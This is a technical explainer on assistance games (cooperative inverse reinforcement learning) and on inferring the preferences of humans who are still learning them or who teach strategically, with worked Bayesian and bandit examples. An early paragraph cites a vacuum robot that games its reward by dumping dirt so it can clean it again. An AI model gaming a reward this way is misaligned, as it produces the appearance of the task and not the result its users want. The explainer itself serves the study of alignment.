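# Assistance games with humans who are still learning their preferences or teaching strategically

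## What an assistance game is and what it assumes about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI assistant who work towards a goal that only the human knows at first. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the assistant has to infer from the human's actions what earns reward. Researchers use the model to study how a machine could serve a person's aims when nobody has written those aims down.

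Writing down a robot's reward function tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, instead computes which reward function an expert's behaviour would maximise. But a robot that watched someone get coffee in the morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The paper proposes a game, which it calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and later authors call an assistance game, in which the robot's payoff is the human's reward. A robot that learns the person wants coffee then has reason to make them a cup.

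### The game as a tuple

Formally, the game is a tuple

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world. A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the assistant (R for "robot", the usual word in these papers). T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of these, θ, describes what the human wants, and r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive when they take actions a_H and a_R in state s. P₀ is a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, and both players know it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

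Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Each player has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the history of states and actions. Only the human's policy may also depend on θ. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

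The parameter θ can stand for almost any goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it to represent the plan of a house in Minecraft, which gives more than 10^400 possible goals. The paper suggests that for a programming task, θ could be a set of tests the finished code must pass.

The reward has no term for teaching or learning. Both players still have a motive for them, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, because they share the reward and both get less of it if the assistant misunderstands the goal. A small calculation shows how strong that motive is, but it first requires a way for the assistant to learn from the human's actions.

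### Inferring the reward from actions

The standard way is Bayes' rule. Before the human acts, the assistant assigns each θ a prior probability P(θ). After seeing action a, it computes

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to": the assistant multiplies each prior by the probability of the action under that θ, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose an assistant is helping to arrange a desk. The owner wants it set up either for writing by hand (goal A) or for computer work (goal B), and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. It then sees the owner push the keyboard aside, which someone with goal A would do with probability 0.8 and someone with goal B with probability 0.4. Multiplying each of these by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. These sum to 0.6, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

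If the owner had left the keyboard alone, the products would have been 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of B would have risen to 3/4. An assistant that sets up the desk without watching the owner picks the right layout half the time. An assistant that watches one action and then chooses the layout for the more likely goal is right with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.7. The owner's satisfaction is also the assistant's payoff, so the extra 20 percentage points give the assistant a reason to learn the owner's goal.

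The numbers 0.8 and 0.4 came from nowhere. In practice they come from a human model, an assumption about how actions depend on what the human wants and knows. The usual choice is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the human favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing anything but a best action approaches zero. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference between their Q-values. If the human moves the keyboard with probability 0.8, β times the advantage of moving it over leaving it is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability is 0.4, that product is about −0.41, so moving the keyboard is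 slightly worse than leaving it.

The softmax rule has theoretical support. If people perceive the value of each option with random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, their choices follow the rule exactly, and for pairs of options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. It is also a form of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same when another option appears. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists these merits but argues that accurate inference needs richer models of how people with limited capacities decide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise, when some departures are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out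 a more basic problem: following the softmax rule exactly requires exact knowledge of Q, which someone still finding out what they like doesn't have.

An assistant that acts over many steps while θ stays hidden must choose actions as well as infer θ. Choosing actions over time with only indirect evidence about the full state is called a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The best policy maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and chooses each action based on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies in their game reduces to solving a POMDP, in which the players need nothing from the past beyond the visible state and the assistant's belief about θ. POMDPs are still hard to solve, but the general problem of coordinating two players with private information is far harder.

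### Bandits, regret and consistency

To describe a human who does not yet know the reward, researchers need a model of learning by trial. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine with a single lever (*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, 2013). In each round, a player chooses one of N options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The average reward depends on the arm, and the player does not know the averages. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the study of such problems to the 1930s and describes the central conflict between staying with the arm that has given the best rewards so far (exploitation) and trying others that might give better ones (exploration).

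Regret measures how well a player handles that conflict. Let μ* be the average reward of the best arm, μ_k that of arm k, and T_k(t) the number of times the player has pulled arm k by round t. Then

regret(t) = Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) · T_k(t).

If two arms give average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, a player who chooses the worse one in 30 of 100 rounds has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6.

A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round, regret(t)/t, falls to zero over time. The player who gives the worse arm 30% of all rounds forever loses 0.06 a round and is inconsistent, but one who tries it less and less often can be consistent. This is a lenient test, since a consistent player may take a very long time to settle on the best arm. A stricter test is how fast total regret grows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) cites the classical result that, for a player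 acting alone, no strategy can make regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of time on every bandit, and that known strategies achieve this rate.

### What the human knows and what the human is trying to do

Assistance games assume that the human knows θ and that the assistant can interpret the human's actions using one fixed rule.

The definition of the game assumes that the human knows θ, but not that the human follows a fixed rule. In CIRL, the human's policy can be any function of θ and the history. The designer introduces a fixed rule when assigning values to P(a | θ), because the assistant needs a model of the human before it can infer anything. Laidlaw and colleagues, for instance, first fix a model of the human and then search for the assistant's best response, the policy that earns the most reward alongside that modeled human. If the actual human behaves differently, the model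 is misspecified.

Arranging a desk, an example that Chan and colleagues use, shows how easily a learner breaks the assumption that the human knows θ. Suppose the owner has a new desk and doesn't know whether the writing layout (A) or the computer layout (B) will suit her. On the first morning she pushes the keyboard aside to see how that feels. She would do this whichever layout suits her better, so the action is equally probable under A and B, and the assistant should not update. An assistant that still assumes the action has probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B raises its probability for A from 1/2 to 2/3. If she continues the trial for two more mornings, each repetition doubles the odds again, and the assistant reaches 8 to 1, or a probability of 8/9, even though her actions are not evidence for either layout. Once she has tried both layouts, the same action may be quite informative,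 so no single pair of likelihoods is right both before and after she learns what she prefers.

A teacher breaks the assumption of a fixed reading, because what her action shows depends on why she chose it. This time the owner knows exactly what she wants, but the assistant does not know whether the lamp has to stand on the left or may stand on either side. An owner who simply arranges her desk puts it on the left every time if it has to be there, and half the time if she does not care. Seeing it on the left therefore raises the probability that it has to be there from 1/2 to 2/3. But an owner who does not care about the side, and who knows that the assistant is watching, can put the lamp on the right to show that the right is allowed. If the assistant expects her to do that, seeing the lamp on the left raises the probability to 1, because she would have put it on the right if she could. *Literal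 or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses an example with the same structure, in which a person walks on a lawn or on the pavement beside it.

A noisily optimal human knows the reward and usually, but not always, picks the best action. Chan and colleagues use a simple version who picks the best arm of a bandit with probability 1 − ε and a random arm with the small probability ε. A learner does not know the rewards and finds them out by trying arms. The closest counterpart to the noisily optimal human is a learner who picks, with probability 1 − ε, the arm with the best record so far. After thousands of rounds the two can be hard to tell apart. In the early rounds, however, the learner's favourite may be a bad arm that happened to give high rewards. Unlike random noise, this error can persist because a learner who stops trying an arm stops correcting a wrong opinion of it.

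A literal human acts for the reward itself, without regard to what the assistant will infer. A pedagogic human chooses actions partly or wholly to inform the assistant. A literal assistant assumes the human is literal when it infers preferences, and a pragmatic assistant assumes the human is pedagogic. What a person is trying to convey is separate from what they know, so the two kinds of label can combine. For example, the literal human in Milli and Dragan's model is also noisily optimal, and a human who is still learning can use choices to signal what the last trial was like.

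People who are still learning their preferences are not rare, at least among shoppers. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent, then asked them ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer right away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation, and all of them asked for help on at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and the examples may have influenced the preferences people stated right after seeing them. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a model in which every user starts with a complete θ.

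### From 2014 to 2026

The idea of a hidden shared goal predates CIRL. In 2014, Fern and colleagues published a "hidden-goal" decision problem that treats the human as part of the assistant's environment. The 2016 CIRL paper made the human a player who chooses a policy, which made it possible to model a person's incentive to teach. It also proved that teaching can be worthwhile, so people have good reason to depart from the behaviour an inference algorithm assumes.

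Two 2019 papers from the University of California, Berkeley, where CIRL also originated, each dropped one of the assumptions. Chan and colleagues removed the human's knowledge of θ and studied an assistant that helps a person with a bandit problem whose rewards only the person sees. Milli and Dragan kept a human who knows the reward and asked what happens when the assistant mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one, or the reverse. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on much of this work and describes CIRL as the case of a fixed objective and a fully informed human. Its coffee robot example shows the limit of that case. If the robot assumes that a drinker who is still sampling the menu has settled tastes, it mistakes the sampling for preference.

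Most formal work still assumes that the human knows their own preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) defines the game with an objective that the human knows, and studies when a pedagogic human can convey it in a single step. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), θ changes from round to round, but the human observes the new θ before acting in each round. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) drops the assumption that the human knows their preferences. It studies how an observer can infer what a learner wants, but doesn't address how to help the learner get it.

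## Inferring preferences from the choices of someone still learning them

Suppose the owner of the new desk uses the writing layout from Monday to Wednesday and the computer layout on Thursday and Friday. An assistant sees the five choices but not how comfortable she was. Counting choices favours the writing layout by three to two. But perhaps she switched on Thursday because Wednesday went badly, and kept the computer layout on Friday because Thursday went well. In that case, her choices slightly favour the computer layout.

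Chan and colleagues use the term "inverse bandit problem" for inferring a human's preferences from choices made while the human is still learning them. The human plays a bandit with unknown reward parameters θ, using a strategy that maps past choices and rewards to probabilities for the next choice. The observer sees the chosen arms a₁, …, a_t but not the rewards r₁, …, r_t, and has to estimate θ. Because the observer only watches, the problem does not cover what an assistant should do with the estimate.

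### Why a learner's choices are not independent draws

A human who knows θ and follows a fixed rule makes each choice afresh from the same distribution. The observer can then multiply the probabilities P(a_s | θ) of the separate choices. A learner's choice depends instead on the rewards she has already received, and θ affects it only through them. Since the observer did not see those rewards, it has to add up the probabilities of all the reward sequences she might have had:

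P(a₁, …, a_t | θ) = Σ_r Π_s P(a_s | a₁, r₁, …, a_{s−1}, r_{s−1}) · P(r_s | a_s, θ).

The sum runs over reward sequences r and the product over rounds s. The first factor, the learner's strategy, does not contain θ. The first round also has no history, so the first choice, such as the desk owner's first trial of a layout, is no evidence about the learner's tastes. Choices become informative only as rewards accumulate.

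In the desk example, suppose each morning is either comfortable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). Each layout has an unknown probability of comfort, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the owner follows a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, repeating a layout after a reward of 1 and switching after a 0. Her five choices then determine her first four rewards, which were 1, 1 and 0 for the writing layout and 1 for the computer layout. Bayes' rule gives an expected comfort rate of 3/5 for the writing layout and 2/3 for the computer layout, and a probability of 0.6 that the computer layout is better.

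If the assistant instead assumes she is noisily optimal and picks the better layout 95% of the time, two of her three writing choices cancel the two computer choices, and the third multiplies the odds in favor of the writing layout by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The assistant now believes with probability 0.95 that the writing layout is better, so it has reached the opposite conclusion from the same five mornings, with far more confidence.

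### Five choices from five learners

Chan and colleagues measured this effect in simulation. Their bandit had four arms, each paying 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and every combination of the four probabilities was equally likely at the start. They simulated five learners:

- ε-greedy picks the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- Win-stay-lose-shift works as above, switching to a random other arm after a 0.
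- Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far.
- The upper-credible-limit strategy adds a bonus to arms whose value is still uncertain and chooses with some softmax noise. Researchers use it as a model of how people play bandits.
- The Gittins index strategy is the optimal one for a player who discounts future rewards and plays forever.

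After five choices, the observer computed two posterior distributions over the four probabilities, one using the correct model of the learner and one assuming that the human was noisily optimal. Each posterior's score is the logarithm of the density it gives to the true probabilities. The prior is uniform with density 1, so its score is 0. A negative score means that the observer's estimate is worse than before it saw any choices.

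| Learner | Correct learning model | Noisily optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The correct model scores higher for every learner. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.49 means the density is about 1.6 times the prior's, and −0.23 means it is about 0.8 times. Three learners score below zero under the noisily optimal model. Chan and colleagues name only ε-greedy and Thompson sampling in their text, but the upper-credible-limit learner has the lowest score.

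Much of the damage comes from the first choice alone. A learner makes it with no information about the four arms, so the chosen arm has only a 25% chance of being the best. A noisily optimal human with the same 10% rate of random choices would pick the best arm 92.5% of the time, so an observer using that model gives the chosen arm a 92.5% chance of being the best.

In the column for the correct model, five choices from a Thompson sampler or an upper-credible-limit learner score only 0.02 and 0.03. They carry almost no information because much of what these learners do early on is random, so the correct model rightly leaves the observer's beliefs almost unchanged. Five choices from a noisily optimal human score 1.55 under the matching model. Over so short a period, the preferences of someone who knows what she wants are much easier to infer than those of any of the learners.

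More demonstrations do not necessarily make up for a wrong model of the demonstrator. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated a learner finding its way around a grid of 25 squares, two of which gave rewards of unknown size. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the prior probability of the true one was 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed a fixed policy had barely raised that probability. An observer that made the opposite mistake, treating a demonstrator with a fixed policy as a learner, did about as badly. Inference was worst from the earliest demonstrations and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common laboratory habit of letting people practise before recording what they do.

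### What a learner reveals by giving up

Discarding the practice rounds would also discard information, because changes in behaviour can reveal preferences that settled behaviour does not. Giles and Chan illustrate this with two actions and two fruits. Action A leads to an apple with probability 1 − ε and to a banana otherwise, and action B does the reverse. The observer sees the fruit but not how much the person enjoyed it. If ε is 1/2, the two actions are equivalent, and the choices of someone who knows this show nothing about their taste in fruit. But a learner who wrongly believes that the action matters becomes more likely to repeat action A after getting an apple if she likes apples, and more likely to switch if she prefers bananas, so her choices are evidence of her taste.

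In the grid, the learner could reveal more than a demonstrator with a fixed policy when both chose quite randomly (β = 2), but revealed less when their choices followed values closely (β = 10).

In a bandit problem, a person who knows the best arm and always picks it shows that the other arms are worse, but not by how much. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that when a learner drops an arm can reveal the size of this gap. A learner can rule out a terrible arm after a few trials, but needs many to rule out one that is nearly as good as the best.

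Their clearest case is a learner who uses successive elimination. She tries all remaining arms in turn and keeps an average reward for each, along with a confidence width C that shrinks as trials accumulate. In the standard version with T rounds in total, the width after n trials of each arm is

C = √(2 ln T / n).

She drops an arm as soon as its average falls 2C below that of the leading arm. The difference was still smaller than 2C one trial earlier, so it must be very close to 2C when she drops the arm, and the observer can compute 2C from the number of trials alone. With T = 100,000, the estimated gap to the best arm is 0.48 for an arm dropped after 400 trials and 0.24 for one dropped after 1,600.

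The same idea works for a learner who follows an upper-confidence-bound rule, though she never permanently stops choosing an arm. She always picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. When she switches from a worse arm to the best one, their sums are almost equal, so the best arm's average reward must be higher by about C_worse − C_best, the difference between the confidence widths. The observer uses the last such switch in the record and again needs only the counts of past choices.

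How accurate can any such estimate be? Guo and colleagues prove a lower limit that applies whatever the learner's algorithm and whatever the observer's method. Take any bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, with average rewards between 1/4 and 3/4, and let E[n_i] be the expected number of times the learner pulls a suboptimal arm i. There is always a second bandit such that, on at least one of the two, the expected error in the estimated reward of arm i is at least

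(1/16) · min(1/√E[n_i], 1).

This is because even an observer who saw every reward would need many pulls of an arm to estimate its average, and the choices cannot contain more information about that average than the rewards do. For 100 expected pulls, the limit is about 0.006. The estimators for both kinds of learner reach this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so an observer who knows the algorithm can do nearly as well from choices alone as from the rewards.

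The limit also makes it hard to infer preferences from good learners. A learner with the lowest achievable regret pulls a bad arm a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T. Halving the limit takes four times as many pulls, so the observer would have to go from a thousand rounds to a trillion. In simulations with two arms, Guo and colleagues found that the squared error fell in inverse proportion to the learner's regret. They also applied the method to battery charging, using simulated data fitted to real experiments. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm chose among 20 charging protocols, with the battery's expected lifetime as the reward, and the estimates of the lifetimes improved as the record grew longer. The method suits this problem because engineers know which algorithm ran their experiment, whereas nobody knows which algorithm describes a person arranging a desk.

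A learner can also do well while revealing almost nothing about her preferences. In explore-then-commit, an example from Guo and colleagues, the learner pulls arms at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), then stays with the arm that has the best average. Her average regret falls to zero, so she is consistent. But the length of the random phase does not depend on the rewards, so an observer learns which arm had the best average but nothing about how much better it was than the others.

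*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* generalizes this distinction between finding the best action and estimating the rewards. An observer that knows only that the learner is consistent can find the best action by predicting at each step that the learner's last action is best. With a fixed set of options, the total reward lost by following these predictions exceeds the learner's own regret by at most 1. But for any method of estimating the rewards, there is a consistent learner for which the error per round never falls to zero.

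An observer can recover the rewards if the learner's behaviour approaches the softmax rule with a fixed, known β. The observer picks the reward function whose softmax probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a learner with β = 1 ends up choosing one option 70% of the time and another 30%, the difference in their rewards is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Such a learner is not consistent, because she never stops choosing worse options, but the observer can infer the rewards from how often she chooses them.

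### True rewards and current beliefs

So far the target has been θ, the true rewards, but a learner acts on her current beliefs about θ, which can differ from it for a long time. If the computer layout happened to give the desk owner two bad mornings, she may avoid it although it would suit her best. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the true reward as what the person ought to be optimising and the changing beliefs as what they appear to be optimising. An assistant needs her beliefs to predict tomorrow's choice, but it needs the true rewards to set up the desk she would like best. If it uses her beliefs for that, it will copy her mistake.

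Beliefs are the easier target in one respect, because they determine the choice directly. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover them for learners who choose at random with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. For each arm a, the learner has an estimated average reward μ_a and an uncertainty σ_a, the standard deviation of her belief. She picks the arm with probability

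q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a).

Here v is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the unique number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An arm becomes more probable as its estimated reward rises. The rule also produces exploration, because an arm whose estimate lies below κ becomes more probable when the learner is less sure of that estimate.

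An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards. Applying the inverse of v gives z_a = v⁻¹(q_a) = (μ_a − κ)/σ_a, and hence μ_a = z_a·σ_a + κ. The observer does not know κ, but it is the same for every arm and disappears from differences. The gap that the learner believes to exist between a reference arm b (the arm she pulls most often) and another arm a is

μ_b − μ_a = z_b·σ_b − z_a·σ_a.

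When rewards have normally distributed noise of known size, an observer can compute the uncertainties σ without seeing the rewards, because σ depends only on the prior and on how often the learner has pulled each arm. Suppose two arms each have a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the learner has pulled the first 15 times and the second 3 times. The variances are then 1/16 and 1/4, so σ is 0.25 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second. If she now picks the first arm with probability 0.8, z is 0.84 for that arm and −0.84 for the other, and the gap she believes exists between their mean rewards is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.63.

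The calculation becomes unstable once she settles on one arm. In the example, misjudging a probability of 0.80 as 0.81 changes the estimated gap by 0.03, while misjudging 0.98 as 0.99 changes it by 0.20, and the error grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Near 1, many different beliefs lead to practically the same behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only what they call relevant rounds, in which the learner picks an arm other than the reference arm and the probabilities of both exceed a threshold. As she settles, such rounds become rare, and her beliefs about the rejected arms can no longer be inferred.

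A single choice does not reveal the probability behind it, so the observer has to estimate that probability from many choices. Petriconi and colleagues mainly do this by assuming that the learner updates her beliefs only after a whole batch of choices, which lets the observer count frequencies within the batch. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 rounds, this guarantees with 95% confidence that all the estimated probabilities are within about 0.06 of the true ones. Few people would make a thousand choices before updating their beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates every round. This version is closest to observing a person, but they have no guarantee for it.

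All the tests used simulated learners. When the probabilities were exact and the learner followed the formula, the method recovered her believed gaps to numerical precision. When the probabilities were estimated from batches of 500 to 2,000 rounds, larger batches gave better estimates, but the learner updated less often. The method also worked approximately for three randomised algorithms that do not follow the formula exactly. With two or four arms, the error was smallest for Thompson sampling, which uses the same beliefs as the formula and has similar choice probabilities.

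One of the paper's measures can be misleading because it divides the total error on relevant rounds by the number of all rounds. It falls over time mainly because relevant rounds run out, while the error per relevant round levels off. With eight arms, hardly any rounds were relevant, and Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading the small figures there as better inference.

An observer can also estimate beliefs and true rewards together, if it assumes how one leads to the other. Hüyük and colleagues do this for choices in which each option has known features and the unknown θ gives the weight of each feature. Their Bayesian method assumes that the learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. It alternates between sampling the rewards she might have received and improving the estimates of θ and her initial beliefs.

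They tested it on simulated agents who matched donated livers to patients. The total error in the eight feature weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the agent. A standard method that assumes the agent's knowledge is fixed had errors of 0.22 to 0.27, and guessing equal weights gave an error of 0.48. There was almost no gain over the standard method for an agent that first learned and then partly forgot (0.246 against 0.251). A method that treats later choices as better than earlier ones had errors above 1.4, far worse than guessing. Its assumption can fail if later patients are sicker, because good decisions can then still lead to worse results.

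Hüyük and colleagues also have a more flexible method, which assumes only that beliefs change gradually and recovers only the beliefs. They applied it to records of American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. The estimated importance of two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, rose in the 2000s, after a severity score that weights them heavily came into use in 2002. It fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority on other grounds, and rose again after a cap on such exceptions in 2015. The method used no information about these events, so it does pick up real changes in behaviour. It is less clear whether beliefs changed, because doctors following a new allocation rule would produce the same pattern without learning anything about which patients benefit.

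### What the observer has to know about the learner

Every method buys its result with assumptions about the learner, and the more it recovers, the more it generally has to assume.

| Method | What it recovers | What the observer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A distribution over true rewards | The learner's whole strategy, including settings such as ε |
| Guo and colleagues | True gaps between arms, and true rewards if the best arm's reward is known | Which algorithm the learner uses and its confidence widths |
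| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consistent learner | The best action | Only that average regret falls to zero |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, softmax learner | True rewards, given their sum | β, and that the learner's estimates converge to the truth |
| Petriconi and colleagues | The gaps the learner currently believes in | Roughly how beliefs turn into choice probabilities, estimates of those probabilities, the prior and the reward noise |
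| Hüyük and colleagues, Bayesian method | True rewards and beliefs | That the learner updates by Bayes' rule, and how noisy rewards and choices are |
| Hüyük and colleagues, gradual-change method | Beliefs | How far beliefs vary and how quickly they can change |

Some of these requirements can be relaxed. Guo and colleagues point out that the observer of an upper-confidence-bound learner can recover the gaps up to a common factor without knowing the constant in the confidence widths. It could tell, for example, that one arm is twice as far below the best as another. Petriconi and colleagues gave their observer a prior variance for one arm that was wrong by a factor of up to four. The resulting errors were largest early on and mostly shrank as the learner gathered experience, because her prior then mattered less.

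The most encouraging evidence comes from Giles and Chan's grid experiment. They varied a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the learner relies on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on her own running estimates. When the true value of λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, five times the prior. Only the most extreme mismatches did as badly as ignoring learning. But all these learners used algorithms from one family, and the observer knew which family. Errors in the learning model matter more when judged by how much reward an assistant loses by acting on them.

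## How much a learner's choices must reveal for help to work

An assistant that helps a learner rather than only watching her still gets all its evidence about rewards from her. In Chan and colleagues' model, the human suggests an arm in each round, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and only the human sees the reward. Someone who learns well alone may not be the best partner, because she weighs each new reward against all the earlier ones, so her next suggestion may reveal very little about the latest reward.

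Suppose arm A has succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and arm B in 2 of 5, and the assistant pulls A again. A's record becomes 9 out of 11 if the pull succeeds and 8 out of 11 if it fails. A learner who compares the arms' records sensibly suggests A in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell from the suggestion whether the pull succeeded. The suggestion of a cruder learner, who reacts only to the last reward, would reveal the outcome.

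### Win-stay-lose-shift

Win-stay-lose-shift is the simplest rule of this kind. The learner suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and a random other arm after a reward of 0. The rule works poorly when she plays alone. Suppose there are two arms, which give a reward of 1 on 70% and 50% of pulls. She leaves the better arm after 30% of her pulls of it and the worse arm after 50%. In the long run she must switch equally often in each direction, so she spends 62.5% of rounds on the better arm (0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.5). In the other 37.5% of rounds she earns 0.2 less on average, so her regret averages 0.075 per round, or about 7.5 after 100 rounds and 75 after 1,000. It grows in proportion to time because she remembers only one round and never settles on an arm, so the strategy is inconsistent.

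An assistant can use the same rule to work out every reward. Suppose there are four arms and the assistant begins by pulling arm 2. If the learner then suggests arm 2, the reward must have been 1, because she repeats an arm only after a success. The assistant records the success and pulls arm 2 again. This time she suggests arm 4, so the second reward must have been 0. She picked arm 4 at random, so her suggestion gives the assistant no reason to pull it. The assistant records the failure for arm 2 and uses its own strategy to choose the next arm. Her next suggestion will reveal the result of that pull, whichever arm it was.

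Before each pull, then, the assistant knows every past arm and reward, as a player who saw the rewards would, so it can run any bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues show in Proposition 5 that with 0-or-1 rewards, some assistant paired with a win-stay-lose-shift human achieves the optimal regret of the ordinary bandit problem. The suggestions don't have to make sense as choices. Chan and colleagues also describe a purely communicative human who suggests one fixed arm after every 0 and another after every 1, which works equally well.

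### How many bits the suggestions must carry

Most learners reveal less than this. Proposition 6 sets a minimum on what their suggestions must reveal, measured as mutual information: the number of bits by which the suggestions reduce uncertainty about which arm is best. Let j* be the best arm, with all N arms equally likely to be it beforehand. If the assistant pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), then the suggestions h₁, …, h_t up to that round must satisfy

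I(j*; h₁, …, h_t) ≥ (1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1.

Identifying one of four equally likely arms takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For an error rate of 10%, the suggestions must therefore carry at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits about the best arm.

With two arms the right-hand side is −f(t), and since mutual information is never negative, the bound rules nothing out. This happens because the proof rounds up when it applies Fano's inequality. Under that inequality, an assistant that is wrong with probability f can have at most H(f) + f · log₂(N − 1) bits of uncertainty left about the best arm, where H(f) is the uncertainty about whether its guess is wrong. Chan and colleagues replace H(f) with its largest possible value, 1. At a 10% error rate H(f) is only 0.47, and keeping it raises the minimum information required to 1.37 bits for four arms and 0.53 bits for two, so helping with a two-armed bandit also takes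 information.

Corollary 7 applies the same minimum to the information the suggestions carry about the human's observations, meaning the arms pulled and their rewards. She can learn about the best arm only through those observations, so help can fail because she does not pass on what she has seen or because she has not seen enough. An assistant that always pulls its current best guess risks showing her too little, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it cannot keep regret to logarithmic growth.

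The bound concerns only which arm is best, not how much better it is. An assistant can therefore help even the explore-then-commit learner of Guo and colleagues, whose choices don't reveal how much the arms differ, but only once she commits. Until then her suggestions are random and carry no information, so an assistant with four arms can do no better than guessing, which is wrong three times in four.

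### Simulated learners with a correctly informed assistant

Chan and colleagues tested these results in 50-round games, using the four-armed bandit and five learners from their inference experiment and adding a noisily optimal human. The assistant was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier rounds, and it received the last arm pulled and the current suggestion. They trained a separate network for each kind of human, so each assistant had a correct model of its partner. They averaged regret over 100,000 games.

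Win-stay-lose-shift with assistance had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index. By Proposition 5 a perfect assistant would have closed the gap, and Chan and colleagues attribute what remained to imperfect training. The rewards gained from assistance varied widely:

| Human | Extra reward over 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 |
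| ε-greedy | 2.13 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.46 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 |

The gains partly reflect how badly each human does alone, since a weak player has more room to improve. The loss for the Gittins learner is another training error, because an assistant that copied her suggestions would have done no worse than she did alone. Thompson sampling is the clearest example of a strategy that does well alone but is hard to assist. Without assistance, its regret grows far more slowly in the long run than that of win-stay-lose-shift, yet its gain from assistance was only 0.60.

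To check whether information explains such differences, Chan and colleagues measured how many bits of information the first five suggestions gave about the best arm. They added versions of ε-greedy with less random exploration and versions of Thompson sampling that averaged several samples before choosing. Strategies that revealed more information tended to have lower assisted regret, with a correlation of −0.82. This is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests, because it comes from about a dozen strategies, most of them variants of the same two. Within each family, the more deterministic learners were easier to help, which is more convincing evidence because only the randomness changes.

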